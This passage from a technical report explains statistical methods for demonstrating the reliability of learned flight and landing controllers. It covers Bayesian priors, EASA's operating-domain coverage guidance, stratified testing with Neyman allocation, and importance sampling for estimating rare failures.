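After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. To have a 50 percent chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion without one.

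Littlewood and Strigini don't regard 10⁻⁹ as an absurd requirement, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and a modern aircraft has many critical systems. They accept that a manufacturer might build software this good, but argue that nobody could know it until the software had been in service for a very long time. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and had to make the plant safe by other means.

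### Starting from a prior

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from analysing the design, running simulations and building similar systems. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and update it with the test results to get a posterior.

The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After n successes in n tests, the posterior probability that reliability exceeds r is 1 − rⁿ⁺¹. Ten successes in ten tests therefore give only about 10 percent confidence that a controller is more than 99 percent reliable, while 200 in 200 give about 87 percent.

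The uniform prior barely reduces the number of tests needed. Reaching 95 percent confidence in 99 percent reliability takes 298 tests without a failure, compared with 299 by the earlier method. The prior also implies, before any test, only a one-in-a-billion chance that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹.

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) based an approval procedure on the uniform prior. They trained landing controllers with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They saved ten versions of the PPO controller, after one to ten million training steps, and two of the SAC controller. They tested each version on up to 100 new simulated landings, with random variation in the starting state, sensors, actuators and disturbances. They counted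 a landing as safe only if the vehicle touched down near the target with both legs in contact and its speeds and pitch angle within limits.

After each landing, Jiang and Yang updated the probability q that the controller lands safely at least 95 percent of the time. Their rule was:

- approve the controller if q is 0.95 or more
- reject it if q is 0.05 or less
- otherwise run another landing

The rule allowed no decision before the 30th landing and stopped at the 100th. It rejected eight of the ten PPO versions within 32 landings. The other two, from seven and ten million steps, were still undecided after 100. The ten-million-step version landed safely 95.7 percent of the time, so it would have passed a simple comparison with the 95 percent target, but its q was only 0.57. The rule rejected the earlier SAC version and approved the later one, which had a success rate of 99 percent and a final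 q of 0.96. Longer training did not reliably help. The PPO success rate fell from 94.1 percent after seven million steps to 87.2 percent after eight million.

Jiang and Yang report that the SAC approval came at landing 74, which is hard to reconcile with their stated rule of approving at landing 58 if there have been no failures and at landing 92 if there has been one. Checking after every landing also gives a marginal controller more than one chance to pass. A controller with a reliability of exactly 95 percent has a 5.1 percent chance of completing the first 58 landings without a failure and a further 2.7 percent chance of passing at landing 92, so the rule would approve it about 8 percent of the time. Jiang and Yang leave how often the procedure approves bad controllers in practice to future work.

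The simulator is deliberately simple. It models motion in only two dimensions and does not attempt to reproduce certified aircraft dynamics, so the results demonstrate the procedure but are not evidence about any aircraft. The target is also much looser than aviation's, since it permits one unsafe landing in 20. With the same prior and a target of one in a million, approval would take about three million landings, all of them safe.

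### How much a strong prior contributes

A prior that favours low failure rates can greatly shorten the test, but engineers have to justify that prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a developer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. A good track record provides limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

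Choosing a complete prior distribution carries a further danger. An engineer may have grounds for being 90 percent sure that the rate is below 10⁻¹¹, but not for choosing the exact shape of a curve, and when the data contain few or no failures, that shape can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having the engineer state only what the evidence supports. The method then finds the prior that gives the least confidence after the test, among all those consistent with that statement.

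Zhao and colleagues worked out the case in which engineers have confidence θ that the rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and want to claim that it is no higher than some larger value p. After n clean hours or miles, the worst prior puts all of the confidence exactly at ε and all of the doubt just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. For small rates, the confidence that survives is approximately

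θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−n(p − ε)))

For a flight controller with a design goal of 10⁻¹¹ per hour and a claim of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives the following requirements for 95 percent confidence:

| Confidence in the design goal before testing | Clean hours needed | Years for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 × 10⁹ | 590,000 |
| 50% | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 340,000 |
| 90% | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 86,000 |
| 94% | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 22,000 |
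| 95% | 0 | 0 |

At these failure rates, almost all of an engineer's final confidence comes from the prior. An engineer who starts at 95 percent confidence needs no test, and one who starts at 90 percent and flies 10,000 hours without a failure ends up at about 90.0001 percent.

Testing has more influence when the claim is less extreme. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles without a death would show, at 95 percent confidence, that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles. Engineers who start out 90 percent confident that the cars meet a design goal of being a hundred times safer than humans need 69 million, and those who start out only 10 percent confident need 476 million. This partial prior cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however many miles the cars drive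 without a death. The advantage of the strong prior also disappears once accidents occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative Bayesian method with a 90 percent prior required about 16 times as many miles as the classical one.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from conventionally verifying a simple safety system that backs up the learned one, or from counting how many similar systems turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini doubt such counts, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. There are also few systems comparable to a learned flight controller.

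Even a cautious calculation can give too optimistic a result if the log doesn't record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The missing detail has no effect until the monitor fails, but a single failure can be enough for it to change the conclusion. Suppose the engineers have assumed a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type. If they know that the failure was a false alarm, they must allow for the possibility that a good monitor almost never raises false alarms and that its few failures are nearly all missed dangers. The false alarm would then be strong evidence of a bad monitor, so their guaranteed confidence falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation restores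 it. If the log records only "one failure", the same method lets them recover their confidence after a finite number of successes. The problem could arise with a network that watches for blocked pitot probes, if its log does not separate false alarms from missed blockages.

Modest claims can still be useful in service. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator starts with a limited deployment and predicts failure-free operation only for a short period ahead. Each period without failure supports a longer prediction. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen 10,000 failure-free hours can expect a 95 percent chance of about 530 more. This approach limits the early risk, but passengers or people on the ground still bear some risk while the evidence accumulates.

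### A bound holds only for the conditions sampled

All of these calculations assume that the tests and future service have the same distribution of conditions. Suppose the landing controller flies ten million times at airports that never have severe shear. It has about a one-in-three chance of finishing without a failure, and that record would support an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per landing. The bound is correct for those airports. At airports where one landing in 10,000 meets severe shear, the same controller fails at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per landing, almost four times the bound, and engineers could not detect the difference from the clean record.

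Jiang and Yang make the same qualification about their landing controllers. It also applies to tests that check a network directly, without flying it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a legal certificate for AI systems. It would use RoMA, a method that makes many small random changes to an input and estimates how often they lead to a wrong output. They report that its estimates came within 1 percent of exact calculations on small versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. But the tester chooses the inputs and the size of the changes, so the result is a failure rate among those changes rather than among encounters in the air. Levy and Perl note that the reliability of such methods depends on how the samples were drawn.

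Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a system needs when it moves to a new setting. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a failure, enough to support the claim of human-level safety there, and the company wants to move it to a second city. If engineers are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, all those miles count there too. If they are 99 percent sure, they need about 19 million more failure-free miles in the new city. If they are 80 percent sure, they need about 170 million, more than the first city required, because they have no separate grounds for confidence about the second. The same calculation applies to a new software version in the same city, and therefore to a retrained flight controller.

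### Reweighting a biased record

If engineers know how the recorded conditions differ from the operating distribution, they can correct for it. Let g(x) be the frequency of condition x in the record and f(x) its frequency in the intended service. Each flight gets the weight w = f(x)/g(x), and the estimated failure probability is

p ≈ (1/n) × (sum of the weights of the flights that failed)

Importance sampling uses the same formula, with a g that engineers choose on purpose.

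In the landing example, the airline avoids nine out of ten shear encounters, so each recorded landing in severe shear needs a weight of 10 and the others need a weight of almost exactly 1. About 100 of the 209 failures in a billion recorded landings happen in shear, so the weighted estimate is (10 × 100 + 109)/10⁹, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

Large weights make an estimate less stable because a few flights dominate it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

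n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose only 10 of 1,000 recorded flights encountered icing, but half of the flights in the intended service will. Each icing flight then gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so the effective sample size is about 40. For estimating an overall average, the 1,000 flights are roughly as informative as 40 flights drawn from the intended service.

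Reweighting cannot account for a condition that is missing from the record. The airline's first 10,000 landings have only about a 10 percent chance of including one in severe shear, the condition that causes 90 percent of the risk. If they include none, the weights are practically equal and the effective sample size is still the full 10,000. If they include one, the effective sample size drops only to about 9,900, yet a single clean landing in shear is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a controller that fails in shear 95 percent of the time. Engineers therefore need to count the examples of each dangerous condition separately.

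The weights can also be wrong. Kaluza and colleagues could not measure how much turbulence airline crews avoid, and the same is probably true of shear. If the right weight were 20 and engineers used 10, their estimate would be about half the true value. A single weight for "severe shear" also assumes that the recorded encounters are typical of those that crews avoided. Crews have most reason to avoid the worst cases, so the recorded encounters are likely to be milder, and giving them more weight does not make up for the missing violent ones.

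### Extrapolating past the worst recorded value

A count of failures ignores how close each success came to failing. Extreme value theory uses that information. Engineers choose a continuous measurement with a known limit, such as the rate of descent at touchdown, and study only the largest recorded values. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts y by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves:

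P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the probability of very large excesses falls. At ξ = 0 the curve becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a fixed maximum. Engineers fit the curve to the recorded excesses, then use it to estimate the probability of a value larger than any they have seen.

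Harry Press applied the idea to aviation early, around 1950. Working at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, he used it to estimate how often transport aircraft would meet the largest gust loads.

In an invented example, a landing controller makes 10,000 test landings. Of these, 100 touch down at more than 6 feet per second, by an average of 0.5, and none reaches the limit of 10. The 3/n bound on the probability of exceeding the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁴. An exponential tail gives a much lower estimate of 0.01 × e^(−4/0.5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would take roughly a million landings within the limit to support by counting. But 100 values determine ξ only to within about 0.1 either way. With the average excess held at 0.5, a ξ of 0.1 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a ξ of −0.1 gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly a thousandfold range. At −0.2 the curve ends at 9 feet per second, so the calculated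 chance of exceeding the limit is zero.

The extrapolation also assumes that worse extremes will have the same causes as the recorded ones. If gusts caused all 100 hard landings, the curve describes gusts and provides no information about shear. The extrapolation is even less reliable when the physics changes. As a gust increases the angle at which air meets the wing, lift rises roughly in proportion until the wing stalls, and then it falls. A curve fitted to gust loads below the stall will therefore overstate the loads beyond it. A curve fitted to loss of height will make the more dangerous error of understating the loss, because in all the recorded flights the controls still worked and the aircraft recovered after each disturbance. After a stall the controls may not work, and the aircraft may lose far more height than the curve predicts.

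A learned controller can introduce a similar break by itself, since its commands may follow a different pattern once the measurements leave the range of its training data. Littlewood and Strigini noted the general problem in conventional software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when an identifiable stress becomes too great. The upset on Qantas Flight 72, for example, depended on the interval between false spikes, and no gradual worsening of values in the earlier records would have pointed to it.

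## Dividing the operating conditions and testing each part

Reweighting cannot help when a record contains no examples of a dangerous condition. Engineers who run their own tests can avoid that problem by deciding in advance how many runs to give each kind of condition. They divide the operating conditions into strata, test each stratum separately, and combine the results, weighting each by its stratum's share of service. They can also see from the strata which conditions they have not yet tested.

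### From an operational design domain to a test plan

Engineers begin by choosing the parameters that describe a condition. For the landing controller, these might be the crosswind, the change of wind speed along the approach, the runway surface, the aircraft's mass and the number of failed sensors. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to define such parameters for the ODD and trace them to the parameters of the larger system. Some ODD parameters exist only at the network level, such as the blur that vibration adds to a camera image.

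Each parameter needs a range, which may depend on another parameter. For example, the crosswind limit might be 25 knots on a dry runway and 15 on a wet one. EASA's definition of an ODD also includes the distribution of the parameters within their ranges, so an ODD contains some of the information in f.

Next, engineers remove combinations that cannot occur, such as snow on the runway at 35 °C. They need a physical reason for each exclusion. An engineer who rules out blocked pitot probes in warm weather because ice cannot form will also wrongly rule out probes blocked by insects.

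Testers then divide each remaining range into bins. A stratum may be one combination of bins, often called a cell, or a group of similar cells. If bins are too wide, a test can cover a bin without finding a failure in it. For example, the computers on Qantas Flight 72 failed when false spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. A test with spikes 1.7 seconds apart would cover the bin from 1 to 2 seconds but might well miss that failure.

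Finally, engineers collect test runs for each stratum. EASA prefers test data from real flights where possible, but suggests synthetic data for conditions such as those at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. Most runs in the dangerous strata are therefore likely to come from a simulator.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA wants data sets to be complete and representative. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those in the intended use. Applicants must set requirements for both (objective DA-04) and check the data against them (DM-07). To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and counting the data points in each. To check representativeness, it suggests standard tests of whether a sample fits a distribution, such as the chi-square test.

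The landing example shows how easily a data set can have one property without the other. Suppose 10,000 recorded landings contain the right proportions of calm air and gusts but none in severe shear, when one would be expected. The chi-square statistic is then about 1, far below the value of 6 at which the test would reject the sample. The data set passes as representative even though it contains no evidence about the condition that causes 90 percent of the risk. (Statisticians often merge categories with fewer than five expected cases before running this test, which would remove shear as a separate category.) A set with 10,000 landings in each kind of weather covers all three thoroughly, but its chi-square statistic is about 34 million, so the test would reject it.

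When some conditions are very rare, one test set usually can't both cover every condition and match how often each occurs in flight. Engineers can keep two sets, or use one that covers every condition and weight the results by how often each occurs. Either way, they need to know those frequencies.

EASA also defines an edge case as data with a rare value for one parameter of the ODD, and a corner case as data with rare values for at least two. A corner case that is not part of the intended function is an infeasible corner case and lies outside the ODD.

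These definitions classify conditions by rarity rather than danger. A landing in unusually cold, still air is an edge case but may be safe. Some dangerous combinations are not corner cases. Heavy aircraft and short runways are both common, but dispatchers keep them apart, so a heavy aircraft rarely lands on a short runway. A search for rare values of individual parameters would miss this combination.

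Errors in the data can also make a stratum look better tested than it is. EASA uses "inlier" for a wrong value that falls inside the ODD, such as a Fahrenheit temperature stored as Celsius. A landing at 40 °F would then count as evidence about very hot days.

### Combining the results

Let W_h be the share of service that falls in stratum h, n_h the number of runs there, and p̂_h the fraction of those runs that end in failure. The stratified estimate of the overall failure probability is

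p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

If the runs are independent, its variance is

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

where p_h is the true failure probability in the stratum. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Adding one run to a stratum reduces its term by roughly W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². For a fixed total, the best plan makes that gain equal in every stratum, because otherwise moving a run from one stratum to another would help. This gives

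n_h proportional to W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. Suppose engineers can run 30,000 simulated landings with the controller from the earlier example, which fails with probability 10⁻⁸ in calm air, 10⁻⁵ in gusts and 10⁻² in severe shear. Its overall failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

| Plan | Calm runs | Gust runs | Shear runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
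| Simple random sampling (average numbers) | 29,700 | 297 | 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Equal numbers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Best allocation | 21,200 | 6,700 | 2,100 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Proportional sampling, which fixes the numbers of landings at exactly 29,700, 297 and 3, hardly improves on random sampling. Three landings in severe shear will probably all succeed, and three successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. About 97 percent of random campaigns would produce no failures, giving an estimated failure probability of zero. Most of the others would produce one failure, giving an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30 times too high.

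If the engineers ran the same number of tests in each condition, they would see about 100 failures in shear, enough to estimate the failure rate there at 1 percent, give or take 0.1 percentage points. They would probably see none in gusts or calm air. The usual estimate of the overall failure rate would then be close to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 10 percent too low.

The standard error is much larger than that because there is one chance in 10,000 that one of the calm runs will fail. A single such failure would add 0.99/10,000, or about 10⁻⁴, to the estimate and make it roughly 90 times too high. This possibility accounts for 90 percent of the variance, which is why the best allocation gives most of the runs to calm air, even though failures are least likely there.

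That allocation depends on the failure rates the engineers are trying to find. They can estimate the rates with a pilot test, but the allocation is then very sensitive to how they calculate them from the results. Suppose 1,000 pilot runs in each stratum produce 10 failures in shear and none elsewhere. If the engineers use the observed rates directly, the formula assigns all 30,000 runs to shear. If they first add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum, it assigns about 10 runs to shear and nearly all the rest to calm air. Equal numbers are a reasonable choice while the rates remain unknown, with more runs later in any stratum that shows a high failure rate.

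### The limit from calm air

The good estimate above relies on treating no observed failures in calm air as a rate of practically zero. The engineers cannot prove that from 10,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, a clean record of that size bounds the calm failure rate only at 3 × 10⁻⁴, and calm air makes up 99 percent of landings. The three strata then contribute the following to an upper bound on the total:

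- calm air: 0.99 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴
- gusts: 0.0099 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶
- severe shear, after 100 failures: 10⁻⁴ × 0.012 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

The sum is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 270 times the true figure, and nearly all of it comes from the calm stratum, which is the safest. The sum is also slightly optimistic, because each bound has its own 5 percent chance of being wrong. To keep 95 percent confidence in all three together, the engineers would have to raise the calm bound to about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The stratified plan is therefore worse for this purpose than a random campaign of 30,000 landings, which would give a bound of 10⁻⁴ if there were no failures.

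Bringing the calm contribution down to 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 million clean runs in calm air, and 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million. Calm landings are easier to simulate faithfully than landings in shear, but the arithmetic in the previous section still applies to them.

Stratified testing is much better at exposing weaknesses in rare conditions. The engineers learn that the controller fails one landing in 100 in severe shear, which random sampling would almost certainly have missed. If a redesign halves that rate, another 10,000 runs in severe shear will produce about 50 failures instead of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

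### When there are too many cells

Dividing the operating conditions into three kinds of weather gives a manageable number of cells to test. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells, and each additional five-bin parameter multiplies that number by five. A campaign of 30,000 runs would leave more than 99.6 percent of the 9.8 million cells untested.

Combinatorial coverage requires tests to cover every combination of bins for any two parameters, or any three, rather than for all ten. The ten parameters form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations. Each run covers 45 of them, one per pair, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. Sets of three parameters have 15,000 combinations in total, which take a few hundred runs. The score is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test.

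Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provided the main evidence for this approach. They studied failures in conventional software, including medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most of the failures depended on one or two parameters, and none on more than six. Covering every combination of six parameters in the example would take at least 15,625 runs, far fewer than 9.8 million.

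The upset on Qantas Flight 72 fits the pattern, since it required only two false spikes a particular interval apart. But the finding may apply less well to neural networks. A fault in a conventional program is often in one branch of the code, but a network has no such branches, and its failures could depend on small changes in many inputs. Combinatorial coverage also does not give a probability of failure, because it does not measure how often each combination occurs.

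Other measures of coverage have different weaknesses. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around all the data points, can count an empty region in the middle as covered. Placing a sphere around each point gives a score that depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100 percent. Vine copulas, statistical models of which parameter values tend to occur together, help testers concentrate on realistic combinations but do not reduce the number of parameters.

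Engineers can also split the ODD into smaller domains and build the safety argument from these. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes such "micro-ODDs", an idea from automotive work, each with bounds on its safety-relevant parameters and its own validation tests.

### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

In its 2024 guidance, EASA anticipates that test data will cover the whole ODD but does not settle how to demonstrate that coverage. ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, came close to a procedure by proposing to divide the ODD into subspaces and check that each contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, the report did not specify the size of the subspaces, and the result in its case study was judged by eye.

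In the paper's own method, engineers first group related parameters, work out which ones depend on each other, and remove cells that they can show to be impossible or harmless. A remaining cell counts as covered if at least one data point falls inside it. The program lists the empty cells so that testers can write scenarios to fill them, and the test set passes only when every remaining cell is covered.

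Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe its state:

| Variable | Bins |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude, up to 1,500 feet either way | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 |
| Time to closest approach, 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 |

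Together these make 55,296,000 cells. The researchers fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advisory, which left 192,000 cells. They did not need to group parameters.

Two constraints reduced the number further. One removed encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to come dangerously close in the time available. With the other aircraft in level flight and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, the largest relevant altitude difference after t seconds is

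h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t) feet

where 100 feet is the threshold for a near mid-air collision. Beyond about 26 seconds the whole altitude range is relevant. The other constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. After both, 76,416 cells remained.

The researchers then counted how many cells their earlier simulations had reached. The 1.97 million rows of data fell in only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent. Of the 76,416 cells left after the constraints, the simulations had reached 2,001, or 2.62 percent. Coverage fell because the constraints removed about 60 percent of all cells but more than two-thirds of those the simulations had reached. The researchers had not designed these simulations to cover the ODD, so low coverage was to be expected, but the result shows that a large data set can still cover little of the ODD.

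The list of empty cells could save testers a lot of work. If they drew cells at random, they would need about 900,000 draws on average to cover all 76,416. With the list, they need at most one scenario for each empty cell, and fewer if some scenarios pass through several empty cells.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination seems too strong. By far the largest cut came from fixing two variables, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory. An encounter in which the other aircraft is climbing or descending may be more dangerous than any in the reduced set, and a test with one previous advisory provides little evidence about the other eight. Restoring both variables would multiply the number of cells by 288. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable for a learned system, because the network could tell one aircraft to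 turn back towards the other, and the tests are supposed to find that kind of mistake.

The researchers say that a covered cell may still be unsafe. They cite a model from software testing in which a test exposes a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Covering a cell meets only the first condition. One clean run is also weak statistical evidence that a cell is safe. Bounding the failure rate at 1 percent in each of the 76,416 cells would take about 300 clean runs per cell, or about 23 million in all.

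### EASA's trials on real data

The most extensive attempt to check data sets for completeness and representativeness was MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project for EASA that ran from May 2022 to May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, which studied three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

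The MLEAP consortium found more than 80 methods in the literature and chose about 20 to test, according to its slides, *EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024). Most needed programming before anyone could use them. The team tried the methods on simple data sets first and did not go on to try all of them on the aviation data.

One method reduces many variables to a two-dimensional plot, assuming that a complete and representative data set will fill it evenly. ACAS Xu was an unusually good test of this assumption, because the lookup tables that its networks reproduce define the whole domain and the data set is known to be complete. The plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres, so an uneven plot does not prove that data are missing, and complete data may not be representative.

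The consortium enlarged the set of photographs with altered copies of existing ones. The points in the plot became denser, which the researchers read as better completeness, but covered a smaller area, which they read as worse representativeness. The researchers also tracked which of the network's neurons responded to each picture. The pattern was the same with and without the added copies, so they concluded that the network had not learned from them.

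Simple counts were more informative. The training set had 3,659 pictures of dents and 28 of lightning strikes, and the test set had 522 of dents and 3 of lightning strikes. Even if the network classified all three lightning pictures correctly, its failure rate on such pictures could be as high as 63 percent, the same upper limit as for three successful landings in severe shear.

Other methods worked only on some kinds of data. A technique for finding the boundary between classes gave a clear result for handwritten digits but no clear result for aircraft damage. The consortium tried four ways of representing recorded speech as numbers in order to compare the meaning of recordings, but none captured meaning. Cleanlab, an automatic tool, flagged 284 of the 3,659 dent pictures as blurry and 143 as near duplicates, which saved human reviewers work but did not replace them.

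The consortium concluded that no single method or tool was enough and that each combination of task and data set needs its own assessment. It identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. All the results needed expert interpretation. It recommended using the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained network's behaviour to find what is still missing. None of the three applications was an inner-loop controller, whose data is likely to be harder to assess because of the feedback loop.

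### Uncertain weights

One objection to stratified estimates is that W_h is least certain for the conditions that matter most. If a record of 10,000 landings contains one in severe shear, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of such landings runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. In the landing example, the shear contribution to the total would then range from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. The 10,000 simulated runs measured the failure rate in shear to within about 20 percent, but the total is still uncertain by a factor of more than 200, and more simulation would not reduce that uncertainty.

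Engineers can respond by setting a requirement for the stratum itself. Suppose shear may contribute at most 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability per landing. If 1 in 1,800 landings meets severe shear, the most pessimistic estimate, the controller may fail in no more than about one in 5,600 of those landings. About 17,000 simulated landings in severe shear without a failure would demonstrate that, which is practical. Uncertainty about how often shear occurs makes the requirement stricter, and if better data later show that shear is rarer, the safety margin is larger. Wind sensors at airports can supply some of those data because they record shear whether or not an aircraft is landing.

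This answer assumes that the runs have the right mix of conditions inside the stratum. Suppose 90 percent of shear encounters are moderate, with a failure rate of 0.2 percent, and 10 percent are violent, with a failure rate of 8.2 percent. The overall failure rate is 1 percent. If testers choose half their runs from each kind, they will measure 4.2 percent. That overstates the risk, but a simulator that produces violent shear too rarely would understate it. Splitting the stratum solves the problem only if engineers know the shares of the two new parts, which are harder to estimate than the share of the whole.

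### Missing parameters

A coverage score cannot show that a parameter is missing from the test plan. Before the Qantas accident, a plan might have listed the number of faulty sensors, the size of the false values and the phase of flight. Testers could have covered every combination of these, and scored 100 percent, without sending two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

EASA calls data that expose such a gap "novelties". They lie inside the ODD according to the existing parameters, but would lie outside it if the description included at least one more parameter. EASA expects specialists to review whether the parameters are correct and complete (DA-07). Such a review helps with factors experts already know to look for, but Airbus's reviews missed the interval between spikes.

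Test results can also suggest that the list is missing a parameter if two runs in the same cell have nearly identical values but only one fails. Engineers can compare the 100 failed landings in severe shear with the 9,900 successful ones and look for what the failures have in common, such as the timing of the gust relative to the flare, when the pilot or autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown. They can then add that factor as a parameter and test it separately.

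This works only if the hidden factor varies between runs. A simulator varies only what its builders programmed it to vary, and if it always delivers false sensor values one at a time, every run will miss the same failure. Real flights contain factors that nobody modelled. An on-board monitor that records unfamiliar inputs can help engineers find these factors, but only after the aircraft has encountered them.

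## Estimating rare failure probabilities by simulation

Stratified testing works when engineers can name the dangerous conditions and when failures in each stratum are common enough to count. A good controller may satisfy neither requirement. It might fail in one severe-shear landing out of a million, because of a combination of gust timing and aircraft weight that engineers had not defined as a stratum. Rare-event simulation makes failures more frequent by steering simulated flights towards them, then corrects the probability estimate for the steering. It helps much less with kinds of failure that nobody thought to steer towards.

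The simplest approach is plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw n operating conditions from f, simulate a flight in each, and divide the number of failures by n. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If a controller fails with probability p in each run, n runs produce np failures on average. Estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p runs. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, that means 10¹¹ runs, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. If each run takes a second, 10,000 processors would need about four months, and engineers would have to repeat the runs whenever they retrained the controller.

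To compare the alternatives, suppose a controller fails exactly when the strength of a single gust exceeds 5. Gust strength follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The failure probability p is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and plain simulation needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ runs to estimate it with a 10 percent relative error.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers deliberately draw simulated conditions from a distribution g that makes failures common, then correct for this bias with the weights f(x)/g(x), the same weights that correct a biased flight record.

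For the gust, g can be a normal curve with the same spread, centred on 5, so that about half of the runs fail. A gust of strength x gets the weight e^(12.5 − 5x), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at 6. Engineers estimate the failure probability by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the total number of runs. The estimate averages 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The weights vary little enough that about 570 runs give a 10 percent error, while plain simulation needs about 600,000 times as many.

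The best possible g produces only failures, in the same proportions as under f. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p and the whole failure region, but practical methods try to approximate it.

A real flight contains hundreds of gusts, and its weight is the product of their weights, so shifting a gust that has no effect on failure still makes the flight's weight more variable. If engineers also shift 20 irrelevant gusts by half a standard deviation each, the example needs about 99,000 runs instead of 570.

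Corso and colleagues train a network to choose each disturbance according to the state the simulated vehicle has reached, instead of shifting every disturbance in the same way. The simulator's dynamics cancel out of the importance weights, so engineers only need to know the probabilities of the disturbances they control. On a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, the method used fewer runs than plain simulation and gave a more accurate estimate. This result may not carry over to aircraft, which can fail in many more ways than a pendulum.

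### Tuning the sampling distribution

In the example, it was obvious where to centre g. In a real simulator engineers have to find out, and the cross-entropy method does this in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of conditions, say 1,000, from the current g and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure and keep the worst 10 percent. If more than 10 percent failed, keep all the failures.
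3. Weight the kept runs back to f and fit a new g to them.
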